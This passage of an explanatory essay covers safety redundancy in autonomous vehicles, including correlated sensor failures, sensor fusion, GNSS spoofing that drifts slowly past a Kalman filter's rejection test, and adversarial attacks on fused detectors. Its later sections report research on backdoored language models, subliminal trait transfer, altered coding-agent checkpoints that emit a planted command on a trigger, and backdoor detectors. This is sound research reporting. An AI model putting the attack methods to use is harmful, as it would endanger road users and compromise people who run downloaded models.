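Among images grouped by the networks' combined uncertainty, the correlation was close to 1 in the most confident groups and about 0.25 in the least confident one. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter would both count as wrong. But letters that are easy to confuse would have the same effect. In either case, agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence than it seems.

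The team also tried training the networks to make different mistakes. Mild pressure raised the accuracy of a pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. Strong pressure brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A network can easily avoid another's mistakes by making many new ones, but such a network is of little use in a vehicle.

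Different views of the same object worked better. In the last experiment, five networks saw three-dimensional digits from five different angles, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, and the average correlation was about 0.25. If a camera and a radar each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses had that correlation, adding the second sensor would reduce the misses only about fourfold.

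These numbers do not carry over directly to a vehicle, as Gottschalk and colleagues warn. Their networks were small, their tasks were simple, and images taken from different angles are much more alike than camera and radar data. The networks also failed on roughly 10% to 30% of the images, and errors that common may be correlated differently from rare ones. The correlation between the errors of a real camera and radar could well be much lower than 0.25. But Mobileye's calculation needs a correlation tens of thousands of times smaller, and neither the physical reasons nor these experiments establish that it is that low.

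### Estimating the correlation

In principle the shuttle's engineers can measure the correlation by counting. They record many encounters with pedestrians, have people mark who was really there, and note which channels missed each person. If *P* is the share of pedestrians that both channels missed, and each channel on its own missed a share *p*, the estimate is

*ρ* = (*P* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

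Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians. If their misses were independent, we would expect one pedestrian to be missed by both. If the engineers instead find 11 pedestrians missed by both, the correlation is about 0.1. Ten extra joint misses are therefore enough to turn near-perfect redundancy into fairly poor redundancy.

Joint failures are harder to measure when the channels are more reliable. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, the engineers should expect about one joint miss in 10,000 encounters. That is about 100 times the rate independence predicts, yet they would have a 36% chance of seeing no joint misses in 10,000 encounters. They would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the channels jointly miss no more than one pedestrian in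 a million, they would need about three million encounters without a joint miss.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that this problem undermines the hoped-for savings in testing. Suppose a developer can tolerate a joint failure rate of *P* and has two equally good channels. Each may then fail at a rate of √*P*, but only if the correlation between them is no larger than about √*P* itself. Even if the true correlation is zero, chance makes a measurement from *N* examples vary by about 1/√*N*. To show that the correlation is low enough, the developer therefore needs roughly

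*N* ≈ *z*²/*P*

where *z*² is between about 3 and 14, depending on the confidence required. For a tolerated rate of one in a billion, that is 3 to 14 billion examples, about as many as a direct test of the whole system would take.

They also estimated that, in their most favourable case, directly testing whether a perception system is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, which is feasible, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

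The way engineers collect the data can also hide joint failures. One way to save reviewers' time is to compare the two channels automatically and have people look only at the cases where they disagree. But when both channels miss a pedestrian, their outputs match, so nobody reviews the case. Finding joint misses requires an independent record of who was there, such as human labels on a random sample of the footage or the known positions of all the dummies on a test track.

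Counting frames instead of encounters causes a different error, because it makes engineers think they have much more evidence than they do. If both channels miss one person for three seconds at ten frames a second, the log contains 30 joint misses from one event. Ten thousand encounters from dry summer days would also reveal very little about how fog affects both sensors.

### Modelling the shared causes

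BMW's approach, described by Werling and colleagues, includes the dependence between sensor failures in the safety calculation. The company used it to develop and gain approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. A simplified example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* starts from the same hope as Mobileye's argument. Three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. The team estimates each sensor's failure rate by adding one to its number of misses and dividing by 1,002, so even the sensor with no misses has a rate of about 0.001. If the failures are independent, a majority vote fails about 11 times in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times the number of encounters used to test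 the sensors.

A common cause could easily change that result. If some condition disabled all three sensors in one of every 20,000 encounters, it would add 50 failures per million, several times the calculated risk. Yet there is a 95% chance that the condition would never occur in a test with 1,000 pedestrians, in which case the engineers would see the results they expected.

Werling and colleagues assume that sensors fail independently only as a first step in their example. They write that using sensors that work on different principles can often minimise the influence of common factors but cannot entirely remove it. They also note that the parameters of the beta-factor model are difficult to estimate from rare failures. Their main method is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which conditions affect which parts of the system, with a probability for each link. Engineers estimate how often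 each sensor fails under each condition, then combine the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

A small example shows why this is easier than measuring the correlation directly. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in fog, and two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians in fog and none in clear air. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. If the misses are independent within the fog, both channels miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 foggy encounters, or one in 100,000 overall. Assuming independence across all weather would give a rate of one in a million. The shared fog makes joint failure ten times more likely, although the correlation between the channels' misses is only about 0.009.

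The engineers can discover most of this by testing each channel in fog, where misses are ten times as common, and finding out how often the route is foggy, without waiting for many joint failures on ordinary drives. They still have to check that nothing else links the misses within the fog. If both channels tend to miss people in dark coats, for example, the calculation will again underestimate how often both miss together.

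The method also covers links outside the sensors. Rain can shorten the distance at which a vehicle detects an obstacle and make the road more slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with longer braking distances. A calculation that treated the two as unrelated would underestimate the number of collisions. BMW's engineers look for such factors in planned test-track experiments. They vary several conditions together because changing one at a time can miss a factor that matters only in combination with another. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several redundant parts.

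This is a better basis for a safety claim than assuming different sensors fail independently, because a reviewer can examine each assumed link and ask for a test of it. But the calculation includes only causes that somebody has thought of. For example, a detailed model of weather and road conditions would not have included the workers who rinsed an A320 without covering its sensors.

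## What a system does when its sensors disagree

Suppose a shuttle's radar puts a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and its camera software puts them at 45 metres. Both may be working properly, since every sensor has some error. The shuttle needs one distance to decide when to brake, so its fusion software has to combine the two readings, discard one, or pass both to a neural network trained to merge them.

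### Weighting each reading

The software first has to decide whether the two readings belong to the same person, a step engineers call data association. If it pairs the camera's pedestrian with the radar's echo from a lamp post, the combined position may not match anything on the road. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls data association the most fragile component of many systems that map their surroundings as they move.

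If the match is right, the usual method gives more weight to the more precise sensor. Engineers express precision as a variance, the average squared error. A radar that is typically off by 1 metre has a variance of 1, and a camera that is typically off by 2 metres has a variance of 4. Each reading gets a weight of one divided by its variance:

fused distance = (40/1 + 45/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 41 metres

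fused variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The result is closer to the radar's reading, and its variance is lower than that of either sensor. But the second formula does not include the readings, so the variance stays the same even when they are far enough apart that anyone should be less certain of the result. If the camera had put the pedestrian at 60 metres, 20 metres beyond the radar's reading, the fused distance would be 44 metres and the software would still report a variance of 0.8.

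A Kalman filter repeats the weighting over time. It predicts the next position from the last estimate and the vehicle's motion, then corrects the prediction with each new reading:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the reading. A precise reading makes *K* close to 1, so the filter mostly follows the reading, while a noisy one makes *K* close to 0. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) counted 18 papers on fused vehicle positioning at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 of which used a Kalman filter.

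### False confidence from shared errors

The formula for the fused variance assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If two sensors each have a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 + *ρ*) / 2

If two sensors each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their readings has an error variance of 0.9, only 10% lower than that of one sensor. A filter that assumes the errors are independent calculates 0.5. For *n* sensors with correlation *ρ* between each pair, the true variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, which never falls below *ρ*, but the filter calculates 1/*n*, which approaches zero as sensors are added.

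| Sensors averaged | True variance | Reported variance | Chance that the truth is outside the reported 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 49% |

The last column assumes the errors follow a bell curve. The estimate is slightly better with ten sensors than with one, but the filter's stated range is wrong about half the time. This matters to any software that uses the range, for example to decide how much room to leave beside a cyclist.

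Two estimates can easily have correlated errors if their sensors share a clock or mounting. In the extreme case, one estimate is a copy of the other. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out that a fused variance of 0.5 is then unjustified, because the copy adds no information.

The same work describes a cautious remedy for cases where nobody knows the correlation, called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, it replaces the fused variance with

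1/*V* = *ω*/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*V*₂

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two sensors' variances and *ω* is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to keep the result as small as possible. For two sensors with a variance of 1, the answer is 1 whatever the value of *ω*. That is a little pessimistic if the true figure is 0.9, but it is much closer than 0.5.

Covariance intersection still helps when each sensor is good at a different measurement. Suppose a camera has a variance of 0.1 sideways and 4 in distance, and a radar has the reverse. With *ω* at one half, the method gives a variance of about 0.2 in both directions, while assuming independence would give about 0.1. The guarantee depends on each sensor reporting its own variance accurately. Either method will give misleading results if a muddy camera still reports its clean-lens variance.

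### Rejecting a reading

Most filters also discard readings that are too far from the prediction. The common rule, which Shen and colleagues describe, rejects a reading if

(reading − prediction)² / (*P* + *R*) > 3.84

For a single measurement, the limit is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, which a valid reading exceeds about 5% of the time. If correlated errors make the filter understate *P*, the limit is too tight and the filter rejects more valid readings.

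Suppose the shuttle uses satellite positioning to track its sideways position on the road, and *P* is 0.05 and *R* is 0.2. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.5 metres, so the filter rejects any reading more than 0.98 metres from its prediction. If a spoofer suddenly moves the false position by 5 metres, the score is 100 and the filter discards the reading.

A spoofer could instead move the false position by 10 cm with each reading. *K* is 0.2 here, so the filter moves a fifth of the way towards every reading it accepts. The gap between reading and prediction settles at 0.1/0.2, or half a metre, where the filter also moves 10 cm per reading. That gap is well inside the limit, so the filter rejects none of the readings. After 50 readings the false position is 5 metres off and the filter's estimate is 4.6 metres off. If a lidar then supplied the true position with the same precision,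 the filter would reject it for being too far from the prediction.

This example leaves out random noise and assumes that no other sensor corrects the filter. Shen's team studied the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo driving system, which combines satellite and inertial data with lidar data that can correct the filter. In a recording of a real drive, the lidar usually limited the error. Even among the strongest possible attacks, 71% moved the estimate by less than 50 cm, and pushing a vehicle off the road takes more than 90 cm.

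But sensor noise or errors in the software's algorithms sometimes made its position estimate less certain, and it then gave the satellite readings more weight. A growing false signal could then pull the estimate so far that the filter began to reject the lidar. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that probes for such a period with spoofed positions and then increases the shift exponentially. With two minutes available and the best settings, it reached an off-road position at least 97% of the time in each of six recordings. When the researchers had to find good settings in advance, the success rate was 84%. They ran the attack on recorded sensor data and assumed that the attacker could follow the vehicle and track its position precisely, so these rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve on a real road.

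Testers can look for slow drift by averaging the differences between readings and predictions. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) tests single readings to catch spikes and a moving average to catch gradual faults. In the shuttle example, a gap of half a metre is only one standard deviation, so no single reading looks odd. The average of ten differences has a standard deviation of 0.16 metres, so a steady half-metre gap stands out.

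A slower drift gets further before averaging reveals it. At 1 cm per reading, the gap settles at 5 cm, and the software has to average about 380 readings before that exceeds the same limit. By then the false position is almost 4 metres off. Real detectors can be slow to catch even obvious drift. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier detector that accumulated differences in this way and took 15 seconds to detect a false position moving at 5 metres a second, which had moved 75 metres by then.

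Another approach is to monitor the stability of the vehicle's control instead of the size of the differences. In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), such a monitor detected a slowly growing error in an aircraft's inertial sensors an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight path became visibly unstable. It might not help against a spoofer who shifts the readings slowly, because a shuttle can drive smoothly while moving towards the wrong side of the road.

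### Fusion inside a neural network

In much current research on object detection, a neural network learns how to combine the sensors. BEVFusion, a well-known design, converts camera images and lidar points into two top-down grids of numbers, stacks the grids, and passes them to a network that finds the objects. Training determines how much each sensor counts, and the code doesn't specify either sensor's variance or when to reject a reading. If both sensors are always present during training, nothing pushes the network to learn to work with only one.

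*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a sensor's data disappear completely. The paper scored three designs on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. The score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer false ones.

| Design | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
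|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion found almost nothing, even though its cameras were still supplying plenty of information. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a camera-only version on the same dataset. It scored 0.356, about 30 times the fused network's score without lidar. Their lidar-only version scored 0.647, also better than the fused network's 0.564 without cameras. The two teams' set-ups differed slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap for cameras. A vehicle can therefore carry two working sensors and still have no redundancy, because its network can't use one without the other.

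Essl's team reduced the problem by training their network on three versions of every example: with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. The network averages the two grids when both sensors are present, and otherwise passes on the one grid it has. This recovered nearly all of the lidar-only performance but only part of the camera-only performance. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly drops sensors during training for the same reason, and reports keeping 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar.

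These methods work best when a sensor stops sending data, because the software can then detect the loss. The new module helped much less with a dirty or fogged sensor, which keeps sending data. Under severe fog, BEVFusion scored 0.345 and SB-BEVFusion 0.357 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and direction. With no camera data at all, SB-BEVFusion scored 0.696. If the fog affected only the cameras, as the label "camera fog" in the results suggests, switching them off would have almost doubled its score.

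Milder damage did far less harm. When Kumar and colleagues laid patterns of real lens dirt over the camera images and blurred the covered areas, the fused score fell from 0.685 to 0.657. In another test, they removed lidar points at random and kept the cameras clean.

| Lidar points removed | mAP, lidar only | mAP, lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.647 | 0.685 |
| 30% | 0.626 | 0.673 |
| 60% | 0.569 | 0.640 |
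| 90% | 0.341 | 0.501 |

The cameras helped more when the lidar was damaged, as an engineer would hope. They added about 0.04 when the lidar was intact and 0.16 when it had lost 90% of its points. But the experiment removed points at random, which thinned out near and far objects equally, whereas real fog weakens distant echoes most and would also have affected the cameras. Because the experiment damaged only one sensor at a time, it measured the fused system under the conditions where fusion helps most.

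*SARFusion* (2026) estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, then selects camera, lidar or fused evidence for each object. This restores something like the weights of a Kalman filter, but the network has to estimate reliability from the same data that may be faulty.

### Deceiving one sensor to deceive the whole system

Several experiments have found that an attacker can fool a learned fusion system through just one sensor. Engineers often count fusion as a defence against spoofing because they assume an attacker would have to fool several sensors at once. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar networks through the cameras alone, using printed patterns optimised against each network. When they attached a pattern to an object, the average detection score for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

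A pattern on the road surface could also hide nearby objects, but only from two of the six networks, whose mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The attack works because the pattern distorts the camera's grid of numbers, and the distortion spreads when the network combines that grid with the lidar's. The difference between networks suggests that robustness depends heavily on design, so a tester should not assume that one fused detector is as robust as another. The researchers needed detailed access to the networks to optimise the patterns, and anyone has that access if the operator downloaded a public model.

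Attacks through lidar can also work. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack that used only lidar spoofing and compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used cameras.

The results for cameras and radar were more lopsided. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged one sensor's data at a time in five networks, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. One attack imitated the motion blur that aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser can cause. At its mildest setting, it cut the detectors' mAP by 14% and 20% and more than tripled the average error of one distance network. Removing 70% of the radar points cut the detectors' mAP by less than 3%.

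That mostly means the radar hardly affected the result. Such detectors commonly find candidate objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match one. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software may discard the radar echo from that person. The scores fit this explanation. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, and under most of the strong attacks both detectors levelled off at about 75% of their normal score. Perhaps the front camera had become useless by then and the remaining detections came from the vehicle's five other cameras, in which case the radar did almost nothing to make up for the loss.

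An attacker who can deceive two sensors consistently has an even better chance, because the false readings support each other. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false object into camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, and fooled a fused detector in 85.5% of attempts across 400 scenes from KITTI. They edited the data directly and did not build the projector and laser that a real attack would need. Aligning the two signals on a moving vehicle would be much harder. Still, no check for disagreement could have caught a well-aligned pair, because the camera and lidar readings would have matched.

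There is still little evidence on fused systems. *SoK* reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, but only a few examine sensor fusion, even though designers rely on it for safety.

Keeping the channels separate until each has produced its own list of objects makes disagreement easier to notice, but designers still have to write a rule for resolving it. If a shuttle brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it will also brake for every false detection, whereas if it waits for both channels to agree, it will miss any pedestrian that either channel misses. The shuttle could also slow down whenever the channels disagree, which allows time for another reading but makes the ride jerky.

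### Removing redundant labels

Overlapping sensors also produce overlapping training data. If the same cyclist appears in two cameras, annotators label that cyclist twice. In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second label helps. For each object in two overlapping views, they compared how much of it each camera had captured. If the difference exceeded a threshold, they deleted the label for the less complete view. They then trained YOLOv8, a popular image detector, on the remaining labels and scored it by mAP50, a version of mAP that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one.

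| Dataset | All labels | Redundant labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-mini, front and front-right cameras | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes-mini, front and front-left cameras | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| nuScenes-mini, front-right and back-right cameras | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Argoverse 2, all cameras | 0.640 | 0.604 to 0.630 |

The three other pairs of cameras in nuScenes-mini roughly matched their original scores. That dataset has only 404 frames, so chance could account for gains of two to four points. Argoverse 2 is far larger, with 187,265 training labels, and the researchers removed between 4.1% and 8.6% of them in each of six runs. All six runs scored below the original, and scores fell most when the most labels were removed. The share of real objects that the detector found also fell every time, from 56.5% to between 53.1% and 55.7%.

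The researchers emphasise how close these scores are to the original, which is fair if the aim is to save storage and computing. For a pedestrian detector, I would give more weight to the consistent drop in scores. A plausible reason for the drop is that deleting a label leaves the person in the picture, so training may teach the detector to treat someone half out of the frame as background.

The experiment removed labels rather than cameras, so it does not support driving with fewer sensors. In a separate, more relevant analysis from the same work, cameras and lidar overlapped most for objects near the vehicle, and removing close-range lidar points had little effect on detection. But that result holds only while the cameras work. If mud covers the lens, the operator wants a second sensor that can detect a pedestrian standing just in front of the shuttle.

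### Tesla, Waymo and the number of sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driving software relies on cameras. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines cameras, lidar and radar. In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor the car should follow when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025). Musk has also argued that roads suit drivers who use eyes and a brain, and that cameras and neural networks are the nearest equivalent.

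Musk's argument is partly right. BEVFusion performed worse than a lidar-only network once it lost its cameras, so adding a sensor can create a new way to fail. Electrek, which strongly disagrees with Musk, accepts that badly fused data add noise. But removing the radar ends the disagreement without correcting the camera. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software has lost its best chance of detecting the error. Musk also told Electrek's editor in 2021 that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, though he said no such radar existed. That is an objection to poor radar, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a second kind of sensor is harmful in itself.

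In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone for driverless cars. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he accepted that cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers or to build an assistance product. But he said "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early to produce a driverless car that is far safer than people. He said the different sensors are "not backups to each other" and together give a much better view than any one of them alone.

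This description fits the experiments on learned fusion fairly well, but it complicates safety claims. If the sensors are not backups, an engineer can't multiply their failure rates as though any one of them could do the whole job, and the vehicle needs a safe response to losing one. Dolgov also said that several kinds of sensor serve as backups against physical failures, such as a leaf covering a camera. Both statements can be true if the remaining sensors are good enough for the vehicle to slow down and stop, but not to finish the trip.

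*Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes a Waymo presentation with examples of lidar detecting people about to step into the road when the cameras had not. Waymo chose these examples, and they do not show how often cameras detect people whom lidar misses.

Waymo's safety record is impressive, but it doesn't show how its cars compare with camera-only robotaxis. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The same article reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.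 Those incidents look more like failures to understand a closed road than failures to detect objects, so they are probably weak evidence for or against lidar.

Tesla's record is harder to use. Tesla reported 7,000 driverless miles at the end of July 2025, when its small Austin service still had safety drivers in the passenger seat. Even with no crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the cars crash less often than about once every 2,300 miles. The federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare and fog concerns a weakness that radar might reduce, but it covers cars whose human driver is supposed to take over.

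More miles would not settle the question about sensors, because the two fleets differ in almost everything else, including software, maps, cities, road types and rules for stopping in bad weather. A safety driver can also prevent a crash that would otherwise count against the system, and the companies may count crashes differently. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Mathews that a statistical comparison was impossible because there were no comparable safety measures. Even if Waymo crashed half as often as Tesla, that would not show how much of the difference, if any, was due to lidar.

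A fairer test would use one fleet that carries every sensor. Engineers would train one version of the software on all the data and another on the camera data alone, then run both on the same recorded drives. They would have to train the second version separately because removing lidar from a fused network can make cameras look almost worthless, as with BEVFusion's score of 0.011. Kumar's results come closest to this test, with 0.356 for cameras alone and 0.685 for cameras and lidar. The advantage for lidar is large, but it comes from one network design and measures boxes around objects, not crashes. Engineers also cannot tell from recorded drives what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, so they would eventually have to test both versions on a track.

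## Where a model came from and what it inherits

A company the size of Waymo can train two versions of its driving software and compare them. The shuttle operator starts with a detector that somebody else trained, and whoever uploaded it may have started with somebody else's model too.

Language models often have several developers behind them. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, reports that the American chip company NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made that model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text written by R1, its own larger model. Someone who checked only the publisher's name, NVIDIA, would miss the contributions of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

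### What passes down at each step

A model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) traces the worry about downloaded models to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoored detector for American traffic signs. It worked normally unless a stop sign had a small sticker on it, in which case it reported a speed limit sign. The researchers then adapted the network to a new task, as the shuttle's engineers would, and trained it to recognise Swedish signs. With the sticker present, accuracy on the Swedish signs fell by about 25% on average. The researchers had retrained only the last layers, a common way to save time, so the earlier layers that responded to the sticker did not change.

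Retraining every layer may not remove a backdoor either. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately built backdoors survived fine-tuning and safety training. They add that these results don't show that every trait survives every change. Useful traits can disappear too, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training.

Merging combines models without any training. If two models come from the same base, a developer can average them number by number:

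merged model = base + ½ × (changes in A) + ½ × (changes in B)

When two models are merged in equal parts, a backdoor in one enters the merged model at half strength and may be too weak to work. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites work on backdoors in adapters, which are small files of changes that users add to a base model. These backdoors can spread as people merge adapters and upload the results.

Compression makes a model smaller by rounding its numbers or removing some of them. Developers try to preserve the model's behaviour, so they should expect most of its faults to remain. Compression can also expose hidden faults. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues prepared language models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved after a user rounded their numbers. Testers should therefore check the compressed file that will run in service, even if the original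 passed.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. It copies none of the teacher's weights, but the student still learns the teacher's mistakes. If the shuttle's engineers use a large detector to label their street images and it misses people with walking frames, the small detector they train on those labels will learn to treat such people as background. Chang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which specially built backdoors passed from teacher to student.

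### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering a teacher model's outputs may not keep its bad habits out of a student trained on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

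Students also inherited a more worrying trait. The team fine-tuned a teacher on insecure program code, which is known to make some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They again had it produce numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

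The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but they reportedly started training from the same initial weights. The pattern suggests that the lists contain no message about owls that every model could read.

A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical numbers, and the teacher's extra training changes them by a small step Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each number. A student trained to match the new output moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

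Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different numbers, it would have a different *J* and the guarantee would no longer hold. The result covers only one small step, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size in real training.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image network. They gave a digit-recognition network extra outputs unrelated to naming digits, then trained a student network to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. The student correctly identified more than half of real handwritten digits, although its training included no images of digits. Students that started from different weights than the first network did not show the effect.

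Later work reproduced the animal experiments and found that the transfer is easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different tokens. Excluding those places from training mostly removed the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Subliminal learning therefore looks like a poor tool for an attacker, who would have to know the victim's base model and rely on the prompts not being reworded. It is a more realistic problem for a company that trains each new model on text from the last one, since the two may well share a base model.

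It also makes ancestry records harder to design. Cisco's definition of model provenance, which Chang and colleagues use, counts formal distillation as descent but not training on generated data alone. A record that followed this definition strictly could omit the owl-loving teacher. A record used to look for inherited behaviour should list every model that generated training data, and the base model each was built from.

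### Altered checkpoints for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how an attacker can use poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to run code on that computer. In related work at Microsoft, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measures how little of a checkpoint an attacker would have to change.

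Researchers altered a tiny part of three freely downloadable models so that each would produce a fixed command when a trigger appeared. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the planted command appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, with success rates of 51% to 84% in the comparable tests. In the main tests, the researchers used a harmless command and checked each model's predictions on recorded sessions without letting it act, so success rates in live use could be lower.

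Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the change. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two altered copies completed 37. A gap of four tasks could easily be chance, and a user who had downloaded only an altered copy would not have the original's score for comparison.

There is no confirmed case of this happening to a real user. Microsoft has not seen its technique used in the wild, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released checkpoint. This is only mildly reassuring, because few users inspect a model's weights. Attackers already use the same public hubs to distribute malicious model files that run code as soon as someone loads them,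 according to *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Safer file formats and scanners address that problem, but they don't check what a model does after it has loaded.

### How backdoor detectors work

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try to extract it from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat training text, searches that text for recurring fragments, reconstructs possible triggers from them, and classifies the model as backdoored or not. It needs no extra training, and the researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

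This should work best when the attacker used poisoned training data. An attacker who alters the weights directly may leave no poisoned text for the model to repeat, so the first step could find nothing.

Zeng and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in a model's weights. Their detector measures how unusual certain neurons' connections are compared with the rest of the same layer, and combines five such measurements into a probability that someone has altered the model. They also gave whole checkpoints to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to judge whether the checkpoint was clean. Each had up to two hours per checkpoint and no information about the attack. Neither method had a clean original for comparison.

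| Detector | Altered checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The first row overstates how well the fitted detector works. All the altered checkpoints came from one family of attacks on three base models, so the 91.4% detection rate does not estimate how often the detector would catch a different attack. The checkpoints were also split at random, which put close relatives of the test examples in the training set. The same problem occurs in medical data when a patient has records on both sides of a split. The test was also small. The detector caught 32 of 35 altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

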